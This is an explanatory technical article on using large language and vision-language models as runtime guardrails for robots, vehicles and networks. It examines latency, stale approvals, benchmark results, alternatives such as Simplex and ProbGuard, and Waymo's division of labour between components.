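# Large language models as runtime guardrails for autonomous control: latency, stale approvals and verification

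## How a language-model guardrail fits into a control loop

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A vision-language model also accepts images. Some designs for robots, vehicles, factories and communication networks use such a model as a guardrail. While the machine runs, the model receives a description of the situation and the controller's proposed action, and its answer determines whether the action goes ahead. This is attractive because some dangers depend on what a scene means. A ball rolling out between parked cars is a trivial obstacle, but it is also a sign that a child may follow, and a check on distances and speeds detects only the obstacle. However, these models make mistakes, and they are slow enough that the scene may have changed by the time they answer.

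### The loop and its vocabulary

An automatic controller repeats one cycle. Sensors measure the system under control, called the plant, which might be a vehicle, a conveyor or a network. A program computes an action from the measurements, and brakes, motors or valves carry it out. Then the sensors measure again. Engineers call the loop closed because each action affects the next measurements.

The control period is the fixed time between one control action and the next. As a rule of thumb, the steering and braking controllers of a road vehicle act every 10 to 20 milliseconds, and the planner above them, which picks the path, acts about every 100 milliseconds. According to Packt's *Understanding the PLC scan cycle*, a programmable factory controller takes milliseconds to complete a scan, in which it reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs. Control loops in network management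 are longer. *Understanding O-RAN* (2022) describes an open architecture for mobile radio networks in which one controller runs loops of 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and another, which works with the network's management software, runs loops longer than a second.

A guardrail is a component that checks a proposed action at run time and can stop or replace it. Its verdict approves or rejects one action in one observed situation. An action is admissible if the stated safety condition permits it in the plant's current state. The fallback is the action or controller that takes over when the guardrail rejects an action, or when an approval arrives late or has expired. A ground vehicle's fallback may be to stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its fallback may be to circle in a safe place.

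The safety condition must account for whether the controller can avoid future violations. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to distinguish states that break no rule now from the smaller set in which the controller can still avoid breaking one later. If the maximum deceleration is 1 unit and the wall is at distance $d$, the car is safe only while its speed is at most $\sqrt{2d}$. At a distance of 8, the limit is 4. A car travelling at 4 can still stop if it brakes at that distance, but not if it waits until 7.9. A command to hold speed can therefore be admissible in one control period and inadmissible in the next.

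### Monitors, shields and Simplex

Guardrails are much older than language models. The simplest kind is the runtime monitor, a small program that checks events against a formal rule as they happen and reports violations. Engineers usually write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold always, next or eventually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) points out that verification before deployment typically assumes a complete and accurate model of the system. A monitor can instead work from the events it observes while the system runs.

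Run time assurance can also override the controller. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use this example because the unverified controller was a human. The assurance mechanism takes the state of the plant and the desired command, then issues a command that keeps the plant safe while staying as close as possible to the desired one. It does not depend on how the pilot or neural network produced the desired command.

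A shield applies this to single actions. Alshiekh and colleagues designed theirs for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error and so sometimes tries unsafe actions. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions before each choice, or checks the action the learner has chosen, corrects it if it is unsafe and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The designers compute the shield in advance from the safety rule and a coarse model of the environment, treating the problem as a game against the environment. The shield allows an action only if a safe continuation will remain whatever the environment does next. For example, it would make a car heading for a cliff slow down long before the edge, while the car can still stop in time.

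The Simplex architecture goes further and switches controllers. Lui Sha described it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can prove a slow sorting routine correct but cannot prove a fast one. They let the fast routine rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items. They also set a timer and check that the output is in order, which takes one pass through the list. If the fast routine is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list, so the output is always sorted, however the fast routine works.

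A command to a machine often has no single correct value to compare it with, so Simplex checks the state that the command would put the plant in. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as those from which the simple, verified controller can keep every later state recoverable. A decision module evaluates each action that the complex controller proposes and switches to the simple controller when necessary. A common test shrinks the recoverable region by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and on the length of a timestep. Sha found the same pattern in the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal flight controller and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region that the secondary controller can stabilize.

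All of this moves trust from the complex controller to the checker. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) allows even the backup controller to be unverified, provided that the runtime checks are thorough enough. The checks must still be sound and finish on time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states that the guarantee of ordinary Simplex holds only if the decision module and the safety controller execute correctly in every control cycle.

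### How a model produces a verdict

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces about the length of a short word; a vision-language model also converts patches of an image into a form it can process alongside them. A guardrail's input contains the observation, the proposed action, the safety rule and an instruction to answer in a fixed format. In the experiments in *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026), one such rule for a simulated sensor network was that packet loss, the share of messages that go missing, must not exceed 10 per cent. The model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. An ordinary program then parses the answer for "approve" or "reject", and a cautious design counts anything else as a rejection. Because the software usually picks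 tokens partly at random, the same input can produce different verdicts on different runs.

The model can process the input tokens together, but it must generate the output tokens one after another because each depends on those before it. The time to a verdict is roughly a fixed time for processing the input plus the number of output tokens multiplied by the time per token. With illustrative figures of 300 milliseconds for the input and 20 milliseconds per output token, a two-token verdict arrives after 340 milliseconds. If the model first generates 150 tokens of reasoning, which may well improve the answer, the same verdict arrives after 3.34 seconds. Running the model on a remote server adds transmission and queueing time.

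### Gate, observer or rule writer

The model's position in the control loop determines which parts of the system have to wait for it. Suppose a driverless warehouse cart sends a command to its wheels every 100 milliseconds. The cart is at the entrance to an aisle, and its planner proposes driving through at 2 metres per second. A worker is standing on a ladder beside the lane, eight metres into the aisle. The lane is clear, so the range sensors detect no obstacle, and a vision-language model needs 1.5 seconds to recognise the danger.

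When the model acts as a blocking gate, the cart waits where it is until the model approves or rejects the proposed action. The cart enters the aisle if the model approves, and otherwise switches to its fallback, perhaps another route. Shraga and colleagues study this arrangement, with the guardrail between the controller's proposal and its execution. The wait lasts fifteen control periods, so the gate can check a decision such as entering an aisle but not each command to the wheels. If the model crashes, the cart stays put, which is a safe failure as long as standing still is safe. Besides the delay, the drawback is that any approval is based on the aisle as it was a second and a half earlier.

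With a parallel observer, the cart sets off immediately while the model examines the same image. By the time the warning arrives, the cart has travelled 3 metres. Braking at 1 m/s², it needs another 2 metres to stop, which leaves it 3 metres short of the ladder. If the ladder had been 4 metres from the starting point, the warning would have come too late. Unlike a gate, an observer allows motion unless it sends a warning, so if the model crashes, the cart has only its ordinary protection unless another component detects the crash.

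Ferrando proposes a more modest role for the model, beside the loop. A model trained on driving logs might predict from a pedestrian near a crossing that braking is likely, and pass that forecast to a formal monitor, which could then estimate the risk of a violation sooner. The monitor discards unreliable forecasts, and enforcement stays formal. This is a vision paper, with no system or measurements. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of LLMs in networked control, reports a related pattern across much of the literature, in which the model resets targets, limits or modes every few seconds or minutes and a certified controller works within them at millisecond rates. When a call to the model fails, the last setting stays in force. A speed limit set for an empty aisle does no harm while the aisle stays empty, but may do considerable harm if the aisle has since filled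 with people.

In the third possibility, the model writes rules instead of running in the loop. Before the shift, a manager types "pass slowly anyone working at height". The model drafts this as a formal limit of 0.5 metres per second within 3 metres of an occupied ladder. Once engineers have accepted the draft, a conventional checker tests every wheel command against it, well within the control period. The cart enters the aisle without waiting, and the checker slows it in time to meet the limit. But the checker needs a detector that can recognise an occupied ladder just as quickly, and the rule does not cover a worker standing on a pallet. Du and Chan cite a similar "safety chip", in which an external monitor compiles the user's constraints into temporal logic and vetoes any proposed action that would violate them.

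A draft rule can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn that a model may produce a specification that is internally consistent but misses the intended requirement. They want an independent tool to check each draft and return any counterexamples to the model so it can try again. This works well when the draft can be compared with something formal. People still have to judge whether "0.5 metres per second within 3 metres" is what the manager meant by "slowly".

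### When the checker is itself a learned model

Older designs put a small, provable component in charge of a large, unprovable one. When a language model serves as the gate or observer, the checker may instead be the most complex component in the system. Hobbs and colleagues call an assurance mechanism "assured" only when its output is always verifiably safe, and a verdict that can differ between runs on the same input does not meet that standard by itself. Du and Chan treat model errors as bounded disturbances. If the model sets a target speed slightly wrong, for example, a stable inner loop can absorb the error. An error in a yes-or-no verdict cannot be small in this way, because one mistaken approval releases the whole action, and only a further conventional check, if the designers have kept one, can still catch it. Zheng and colleagues accordingly keep the model outside the part of the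 system that must be trusted, and Du and Chan's preferred architecture passes all the model's outputs through a safety filter.

The usual Simplex margin allows for one timestep because the check finishes within it, but a language model's verdict rests on an older observation. Shraga and colleagues measure that observation's age, $K$, from when the sensors took it until the action takes effect, in whole control periods rounded up. A delay of 2 seconds with a control period of 0.25 seconds gives $K = 8$. Let $g(a, x) = 1$ if action $a$ is admissible in situation $x$, and 0 otherwise. The model examined situation $x_t$, so a correct approval establishes only that $g(a, x_t) = 1$. The action takes effect $K$ periods later, when safety requires $g(a, x_{t+K}) = 1$.

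The cart can go wrong in two ways. The model may mistake the worker's legs for part of the shelving, or it may correctly find an aisle empty and someone may walk in during the next second and a half. Better judgement would prevent only the first error. A guardrail therefore needs separate checks that the verdict was right when it was given and that it is still right when the action takes effect.

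## The case for and against a language model as the checker

A language model that approves actions adds seconds of delay, and mistakes of its own, to a system whose ordinary checks finish in milliseconds. The argument for using one anyway has four premises:

1. Some hazards will be missing from any list of rules that engineers draw up in advance.
2. Language models recognise some of these hazards.
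3. The harm that the models prevent exceeds the harm that their errors cause.
4. Their verdicts arrive in time.

The argument holds only if all of these conditions are met. For example, a model that always recognises a burning landing pad can't help a drone avoid it if the model answers after touchdown.

A short calculation shows what the comparison of harms involves. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of checks involve a hazard that no other safeguard would catch. The model rejects a fraction $r$ of those actions in time, and it also rejects a fraction $f$ of the harmless ones. If an accident costs $H$ and a needless stop costs $c$, the guardrail is worth having only when

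$$p\,r\,H > (1-p)\,f\,c.$$

If one such hazard occurs in 10,000 checks, with $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0.01$, the model prevents about 0.9 accidents and causes about 100 needless stops. The check is then worthwhile only if an accident does more harm than about 111 needless stops. This condition is easy to meet if a stop delays a warehouse cart by a few seconds, but much harder if stopping on a motorway can cause a crash. Engineers can estimate $r$ and $f$ only by verifying the model's verdicts, and $r$ also depends on latency, because a late rejection doesn't prevent the accident. The premises about harm and time therefore depend on verification and timing, while the claims about unlisted hazards and recognition are easier to test on their own.

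### Hazards that nobody listed

A car following a truck that carries traffic lights to a building site may brake on an open road, even though its components are all working correctly. The detector correctly reports traffic lights, and the rule that tells the car to obey them is also correct, but these lights control nothing. Elhafsi and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, built an early monitor for such cases, in which a language model reasoned step by step about whether any object in the scene could confuse the controller. They tested it on a driving system with hand-written decision logic and on a learned policy for handling objects, and the model's explanations generally agreed with human judgement. Language models have advanced a great deal since 2023, but such cases are still a problem.

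A landing pad covered in burning debris is another kind of semantic hazard. The drone's position, speed and descent rate are within limits, and the pad is where the map shows it. If the debris lies flat, an obstacle check may not detect it.

One objection is that each of these cases can become a rule once somebody has thought of it. Engineers could tell the car to ignore traffic lights that move along with a vehicle, and tell the drone not to land on anything hot. *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes three driving tasks as hard to encode: yielding to an emergency vehicle, following a temporary layout through roadworks and stopping for a school bus. But the law already states the school-bus rule. The car lacks a detector that can tell when the rule applies, and a better detector need not be a language model.

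The premise is strongest for hazards that nobody has thought of. It concerns the list as a whole, which is never finished even though each entry is easy to add after the fact. In *Vision and Language*, Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026) worked with COOOL, a collection of about 200 dashcam videos of unexpected road hazards, such as a deer crossing or a pedestrian falling into the road. Many of the hazards fill less than 50 by 50 pixels when the driver starts to react. The researchers could still sort the videos into seven broad types, including animals, road debris and low visibility, and they added a general "hazard" category for anything else. So even unexpected hazards fall largely under familiar headings. The premise still holds in a weaker form, because a heading such as "road debris" is much less specific than a rule that a program can check. A handful of striking cases cannot show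 how much harm comes from hazards outside every list.

### What the models recognise

Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HomeSafe-Bench*, tested whether models could recognise hazards in 438 videos of robots doing dangerous things at home. They took the causes of accidents from a language model and from US hospital injury records, then made the videos with a video generator and a physical simulator. Annotators marked when the robot first visibly heads towards danger, the point of no return, and the impact. A warning counts as well timed if it comes after the first visible sign and at least 200 milliseconds before the point of no return. The models watched overlapping two-second windows and either answered "Safe" or gave the time of the hazard.

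| Model | Reported a hazard at any time | Warned before any visible sign | Well timed | Late, but before impact | No warning before impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 97% | 54% | 22% | 15% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94% | 67% | 15% | 9% | 10% |
| VITA-1.5 | 89% | 77% | 8% | 2% | 14% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75% | 38% | 14% | 19% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 51% | 11% | 7% | 26% | 55% |

The high detection rates in the first column are less impressive than they look, because every video contains a hazard and an alarm that never switched off would score 100 per cent. Most of the models with high detection rates raised the alarm before any hazard was visible in about half the videos or more, and the best of them, InternVL3.5-8B, gave a well-timed warning in fewer than a quarter. Qwen3-VL-4B raised far fewer premature alarms but gave no warning before impact in more than half the videos. The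 timing scores also flatter the models, because they use the moment in the video that the model identifies and leave out the seconds it takes to answer.

These results are also difficult to use in support of the argument because the benchmark tests only hazards that a person or model was able to list. A language model supplied many of the accident causes. Testing unlisted hazards would require incidents that surprised the people who wrote the lists.

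A language model scored better on a narrower task in simulated driving. Cheng and colleagues showed GPT-5-mini individual frames from the CARLA simulator involving emergency vehicles, roadworks and school buses. It classified 94 per cent of the frames correctly and caught 90 per cent of the unsafe ones. When the researchers changed the layout, lighting and vehicles but kept the same three rules, it classified 85 per cent correctly and still caught 90 per cent of the unsafe frames. It did worst on roadworks, catching only 74 per cent of the unsafe frames in the changed scenes.

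A general model can be very bad at judging where a vehicle will end up, even if it can recognise what a scene means. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, a text description of a simulated car's position, heading and distances to obstacles, and asked it to act as the guardrail. GPT-5 judged unsafe 94 per cent of the actions after which the best recovery policy could still have kept the car safe. When GPT-5 chose the recovery actions, the car reached its goal in 39.5 per cent of runs. These results are good evidence against letting a language model replace the braking check, though they are poor evidence about whether one can recognise a hazard such as burning debris.

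Models therefore do recognise some semantic hazards, as the premise states. But a gate must recognise hazards at the right moment and with few false alarms, and the models fell well short of this on the household videos. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5-mini all date from 2025, so newer models may well do better.

### The case against

The first objection to using a language model as the checker is delay. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-5-mini took a median of 2.9 seconds to return a verdict through a cloud service. Pu and colleagues tried to shorten the wait with HD-Guard, in which a smaller model labels frames green, yellow or red and a larger one examines the yellow cases. A red label triggers an immediate stop, even if the larger model is still running. HD-Guard still averaged 3.1 seconds, almost the same as the small model alone. They argue that it also tends to identify hazards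 2.39 seconds early, which offsets most of the wait. On those averages, a warning would still come about 0.7 seconds late, and early identification is a questionable thing to rely on because the same tendency produces the false alarms. A designer can also keep a fallback available while the model runs, as AESOP does for drones, but that limits what the vehicle may do in the meantime.

Five per cent of GPT-5-mini's verdicts took longer than 3.7 seconds. Neither that figure nor the average limits how long the slowest verdict could take, because answer length and network delay both vary. The model's errors have no guaranteed limit either, since a score of 94 per cent describes only the frames in the test. By contrast, the braking limit of $\sqrt{2d}$ from the previous section holds at every distance, as long as the brakes perform as assumed.

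The checker may also fail in the same situations as the controller. Suppose a controller proposes a dangerous action once in 100 decisions and the checker misses one dangerous action in ten. If the errors are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in 1,000 decisions. But if both are vision-language models with similar training, scenes that cause errors in one will often cause errors in the other. If the checker misses half of the controller's mistakes, a dangerous action gets through once in 200 decisions, five times as often, even though the checker's average score on a general test might not change. Shared inputs can also make the errors overlap. A monitor that works from the car's own list of detected objects cannot account for an object that the detector missed, and RoboGuard, a guardrail for robots run by language models, likewise depends on the robot's own map of its surroundings.

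A language model checker can also stop the system needlessly. Pu and colleagues conclude that the top-scoring models raise false alarms too often to be practical for industry, because frequent stopping is costly. Stopping may be dangerous as well. Pandya and colleagues point out that refusing to steer a car as it approaches an obstacle at high speed can cause an accident.

This matters mainly because there are faster checkers than language models. The case for using a language model depends on what those checkers would miss.

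### A table of probabilities

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a Markov chain for the check instead of a language model. Experts choose a set of yes-or-no properties that matter for a safety rule, such as whether the light ahead is red, whether a pedestrian is ahead and whether the vehicle has stopped. Each combination of answers is a state. From recorded runs, a program counts how often each state follows each other state and estimates the probability of each transition. In a household example, 31 of the 184 recorded transitions from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to "stove on", so the estimated probability is about 17 per cent. The chain assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. The monitor uses the chain to calculate the probability that the system will stay safe, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold $\theta$.

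The researchers tested the monitor on seven scenarios in the Apollo driving simulator, giving it 30 recorded runs of each to learn from. It gave a warning before every violation. At $\theta = 0.3$ it raised no false alarms on separate safe runs, and its average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across the scenarios. However, three of the seven averages were under a second, and one check took about 101 milliseconds, so the shortest warning would have arrived after the violation. The paper's longest warning time, 38.66 seconds, comes from $\theta = 0.7$, where the monitor gave warnings so readily that it raised false alarms on every safe run.

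For household robots, precomputing the answer for each state brought the check below 50 milliseconds. Without a monitor, a robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 40.6 per cent of runs and completed 59.4 per cent of its tasks. Halting the robot at the strictest threshold cut unsafe runs to 2.6 per cent, but it also cut task completion to 10.4 per cent. When the monitor instead warned the model and let it reconsider, 14.1 per cent of runs were unsafe and the robot completed 47.7 per cent of its tasks. Fast checkers, too, evidently cause needless stops.

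This monitor would miss the burning landing pad unless somebody had included a property for fire, because the pad would otherwise produce the same ones and zeros as a clean one. It would also fail with the truck, because it takes the colour of the traffic light from the vehicle's own perception software and would treat the cargo as a signal. More data would not fix this, because Wang and colleagues' statistical guarantee, which needs at least 185 runs for the driving models, bounds the error in the learned probabilities but does not cover a badly chosen set of properties.

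### A guardrail that learns to recover

Pandya and colleagues take their alternative from control theory. Let the margin $\ell(s)$ be the distance between the plant's state $s$ and failure, with a negative value once it has failed. The value of a state is

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{t \ge 0}\,\ell(s_t),$$

the smallest margin that the system will ever have if the best possible policy $\pi$ controls it from now on. For the car approaching a wall with a maximum deceleration of 1 unit, the best policy is to brake at once. The car then travels $v^2/2$ before it stops, so $V = d - v^2/2$. At a distance of 8 and a speed of 3, $V$ is 3.5. At a speed of 5 it is $-4.5$, so a crash is already unavoidable. The guardrail scores each proposed action in the same way, by asking how close to failure the system would come if it took the action and then recovered as well as it could. If the score is not positive,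 the guardrail substitutes a recovery action.

No simple formula gives this value when the input is a text description, so the researchers used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a small language model, with about a billion parameters, to estimate it. In the driving test that GPT-5 did badly on, the trained guardrail, ReGuard, brought the car to its goal in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent. A guardrail with access to the exact state reached the goal in 85.2 per cent and failed in 13.2 per cent. ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover, and flagged only 56 per cent of the actions that its recovery policy could not rescue. The researchers also paired a good recovery policy with a monitor trained only to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. This helped little, because failure was often unavoidable by the time the monitor raised an alarm.

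ReGuard's margin in these tests is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. A fire on an otherwise clear lane or a police officer's raised hand does not reduce it. The training could include such dangers if the simulator reproduced their consequences, but someone would have to think of them first. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a fixed safety specification and a simulator with reliable safety outcomes.

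### Copying the model's judgement

Cheng and colleagues come closer to preserving what a language model contributes. During training, a vision-language model labels every tenth camera frame safe or unsafe, and the next nine frames get the same label. A smaller network learns to compress the camera images into a compact internal state and to predict how that state will develop. A simple classifier then learns to separate safe states from unsafe ones. On the road, only the small networks run. They also predict 50 steps ahead, or five seconds at ten frames a second, and a filter stops the alarm from flickering when the classifier's score is near the threshold.

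The result, LSRE, takes a median of 9.44 milliseconds per frame, against 2,917 for GPT-5-mini, though GPT-5-mini's figure includes network time, so part of the gap comes from where the model runs. LSRE was less accurate overall, at 90 per cent against 94, but it caught slightly more of the unsafe frames, 94 per cent against 90. In half an hour of ordinary simulated driving, it wrongly flagged 0.98 per cent of frames, or about 18 seconds of false alarms at ten frames a second. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether the car responds by slowing down or braking hard.

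These results all come from simulations of three kinds of hazard. On a second version of each, with new surroundings and only ten training clips, LSRE's accuracy fell to 81 per cent, and it missed nearly a quarter of the unsafe frames for roadworks. The researchers did not test it on a category absent from the training data, such as a burning vehicle. A large model may recognise one from its general knowledge, but the copy has learned the large model's answers only for the scenes in its training set. Much broader training would narrow the gap, but it could not include scenes that nobody had imagined.

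The hazard screen that Greer and colleagues describe depends less on a list. It uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a phrase, to compare each camera frame with "hazard on the road" and "normal driving scene". If the first score exceeds the second by a set margin, the screen raises an alarm. The check is quick because CLIP generates no text, and the word "hazard" can cover things that nobody named. But the score does not identify the danger or suggest a response, and the researchers chose the margin using videos of known hazards. In a separate experiment, feeding scene-level representations of this kind directly into a planner did not make its trajectories more accurate.

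### Waymo's division of labour

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a vision-language model but does not appear to use it as the checker. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, that interprets rare scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire, and the model can signal the car to turn around or take another route even if the lanes around the fire are clear. A third network uses the output of both components to generate the car's trajectories. The full-size models are too large to run in the vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them, much as Cheng and colleagues do. A separate validation layer on board then checks the trajectories.

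Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes vision-language models as "too slow for real-time control" and as lacking sufficient spatial awareness on their own. The validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, says that even the best models still hallucinate and that a car can't start over after an error.

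Waymo has more driverless experience than almost any other company, and in its design the language model helps propose actions while another component makes the final decision. This is useful evidence about engineering judgement, but much weaker evidence that the system works because of that division. Waymo reports more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but the figure describes the whole system. Neither post reports how often the vision-language model recognises a hazard, how long it takes or how often the validation layer overrules a trajectory. Waymo also had a reason to present its system favourably. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reported that the first post followed several incidents in which the company's cars had killed pets.

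Waymo describes the validation layer as AI-based, drawing on reinforcement learning and on reasoning inspired by generative AI, so it is not the small, provable checker of the Simplex tradition either. Waymo also calls the layer independent, but according to the 2025 account, the network that generates the trajectories also generates signals for validating them. An error in that network could therefore affect both the trajectories and their validation.

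If the vision-language model overlooks the fire in the burning vehicle, the planner may propose driving past in the open lane. A check of physics and law would allow that trajectory, because it hits nothing and may break no traffic law. Waymo has not said whether its validation layer would recognise the fire. If it would not, the vision-language model is the car's only safeguard against dangers that depend on what the scene means, while the car has two safeguards against a collision.

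## How long a verdict takes and what that costs

Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control, but the acceptable delay depends on the machine. In half a second, a cart moving at 0.3 m/s travels 15 centimetres and a car at motorway speed travels 15 metres. Whether a model is fast enough also depends on which delays the designer counts, because the model's computing time is only part of the time between a hazard appearing and the start of braking.

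### Where the time goes

Suppose a car sends one camera image a second to a model on a remote server. The illustrative figures below break down the time.

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a frame | The hazard appears just after the camera has taken an image | 0 to 1,000 ms |
| Sensing and preprocessing | The camera reads out the image, and software converts it into the model's input | 50 ms |
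| Transport | The network carries the image to the server and the answer back | 100 ms |
| Queueing | The request waits behind other requests | 0 ms on an idle server, with no fixed limit on a busy one |
| Inference | The model processes the input and generates the verdict | 340 ms |
| Actuation | Software parses the verdict and the brakes build up pressure | 150 ms |

Without a queue, 640 milliseconds pass between the image and the braking, although a benchmark of the model alone would show 340. Latency starts when the sensor takes the observation, so it excludes the wait for a frame, but the car keeps moving towards the hazard during that wait. Counting the wait, the car starts braking up to 1.64 seconds after the hazard appears. Running the model on board removes the transport time, and also the queue if nothing else uses the processor.

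### Typical times and upper limits

Half of all verdicts arrive within the median time. The tail is the slowest few per cent, which engineers usually describe by the 95th or 99th percentile. The worst case is the longest time that can occur under stated conditions. Measurements alone can't establish it, because a later verdict may be slower than any measured so far.

A safety argument needs an upper bound on latency because the car has to stop every time, not just in a typical case. An observer that gives two verdicts a second and meets its deadline 99 per cent of the time is late about once every 50 seconds. That might be tolerable if hazards were rare and late verdicts came at random. But a busy server can stay slow for minutes, and a model that reasons before answering may well take longest on confusing scenes, where the verdict matters most.

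Output length greatly affects these times. *Latency-Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models for Natural-Language Robot Navigation* measured how long models took to handle robot commands, with 200 to 250 trials per model.

| Model | Mean output tokens | Mean latency | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22 | 0.97 s | 0.23 s |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34 | 2.71 s | 0.55 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 356 | 9.57 s | 9.09 s |
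| GPT-5 | 516 | 12.14 s | 3.80 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 773 | 9.85 s | 5.46 s |

All five models succeeded in at least 99.5 per cent of trials, so the long answers gained almost nothing on this easy task. These are older models and the absolute times will have changed, so the spread is more informative. DeepSeek-R1's standard deviation is nearly as large as its mean, so some answers took far longer than ten seconds.

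Even the steadiest model in the table has no useful upper bound on how long a verdict takes. For any distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Cantelli's inequality limits the chance of a value above $\mu + k\sigma$ to at most $1/(1+k^2)$. Reducing that chance to one in 10,000 requires a $k$ of about 100. For GPT-3.5 Turbo this gives a limit of about 24 seconds, 25 times the mean, and the limit holds only if the mean and spread stay the same on another day and another network. Testing can establish a tighter limit, but engineers would need about 30,000 independent verdicts without a late one to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 is late.

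Variable output length is a problem for systems with hard deadlines, as Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noted in *GoEx*, a design for software that carries out actions generated by language models. One remedy is a cap on output tokens. If the input size is also fixed and the processor runs nothing else, inference time varies much less, though the processor may still slow down when it overheats. The system can also limit the wait with a timer and treat a late verdict as a rejection. This does not make the model faster, but slow answers then cause needless stops instead of late ones, provided the vehicle can still reach its fallback when the timer runs out.

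### Sharing a processor

When several jobs share a processor, engineers can use schedulability analysis to check whether each will meet its deadline. They need to know the longest running time of each job, how often jobs arrive and the order in which the processor runs them. Suppose a verdict never needs more than 300 milliseconds of computing, no other job needs more than 900 milliseconds, and only one verdict is outstanding at a time. If the processor runs verdicts first but must finish any job it has started, a verdict may take up to 1.2 seconds. If it can interrupt the other job within 5 milliseconds, the maximum falls to 305 milliseconds.

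Such fast interruption seems feasible. *FlowPrefill* (2026) lets a server interrupt a request between individual operations while the model is processing its input. In the tests, urgent requests waited at most 4.5 milliseconds for the interruption, though this is not a proven upper limit.

The analysis fails if nobody limits the other work. *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees* (2026) proves that latency grows indefinitely under any scheduling method if the expected workload exceeds the memory a server has for requests in progress. A server with enough capacity on average can still run short for a while, because requests come in bursts and, as *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026) points out, the length of each answer isn't known in advance.

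Tsai (2026), in *Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners*, puts a small, fixed guard around a learned program that decides which requests a shared server accepts. In each time window, the guard is guaranteed to admit requests from a protected class up to a reserved number, whatever the learned program proposes. The guarantee that these requests also finish on time is weaker. It requires enough capacity, a limited backlog, suitable scheduling and a valid upper limit on how long the server takes to process each request.

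In Tsai's experiment, two graphics processors ran a 35-billion-parameter model that gave answers of about 16 tokens. Between 86 and 94 per cent of protected requests missed a deadline of 1.82 seconds without the guard, while none of 2,880 missed it with the guard, over 40 runs. But when Tsai reserved 119 per cent of the places the server could handle, 69 per cent of the protected requests were late. The guard's guarantee takes the longest processing time as an input, so engineers still have to establish that time separately. Tsai leaves a complete worst-case theorem to future work.

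A scheduler can at least predict that a verdict will arrive too late to be useful. *EdgePace* (2026), a scheduler for processors that run a language model beside more urgent jobs, computes

$$L_{\text{fresh}} = (d_{\text{fresh}} - t) - \hat{S},$$

where $t$ is the current time, $d_{\text{fresh}}$ is the time at which the answer expires, counted from the original observation, and $\hat{S}$ is the estimated time still needed to finish and deliver it. If a verdict expires 1,000 milliseconds after the image, 300 have passed and the model needs another 500, the scheduler can delay it by up to 200. A negative result means that the verdict will probably come too late. It isn't certain, because $\hat{S}$ is an estimate.

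### From seconds to metres

Consider a car travelling at 15 m/s, or 54 km/h, that can brake at 6 m/s². A parallel observer watches the road, and the car keeps its speed until the observer raises an alarm. If $v$ is the speed, $a$ the deceleration, $w$ the wait for a frame and $L$ the latency, the car stops within

$$D = v(w + L) + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Braking takes $15^2/12 = 18.75$ metres. A verdict that takes 0.5 seconds adds 7.5 metres, and one that takes 2 seconds adds 30. If the observer takes one frame a second, the hazard may appear just after a frame, which can add as much as 15 metres more.

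| Latency | Stopping distance if a frame catches the hazard at once | Stopping distance if the hazard just misses a frame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.75 m | – |
| 0.5 s | 26.25 m | 41.25 m |
| 2 s | 48.75 m | 63.75 m |

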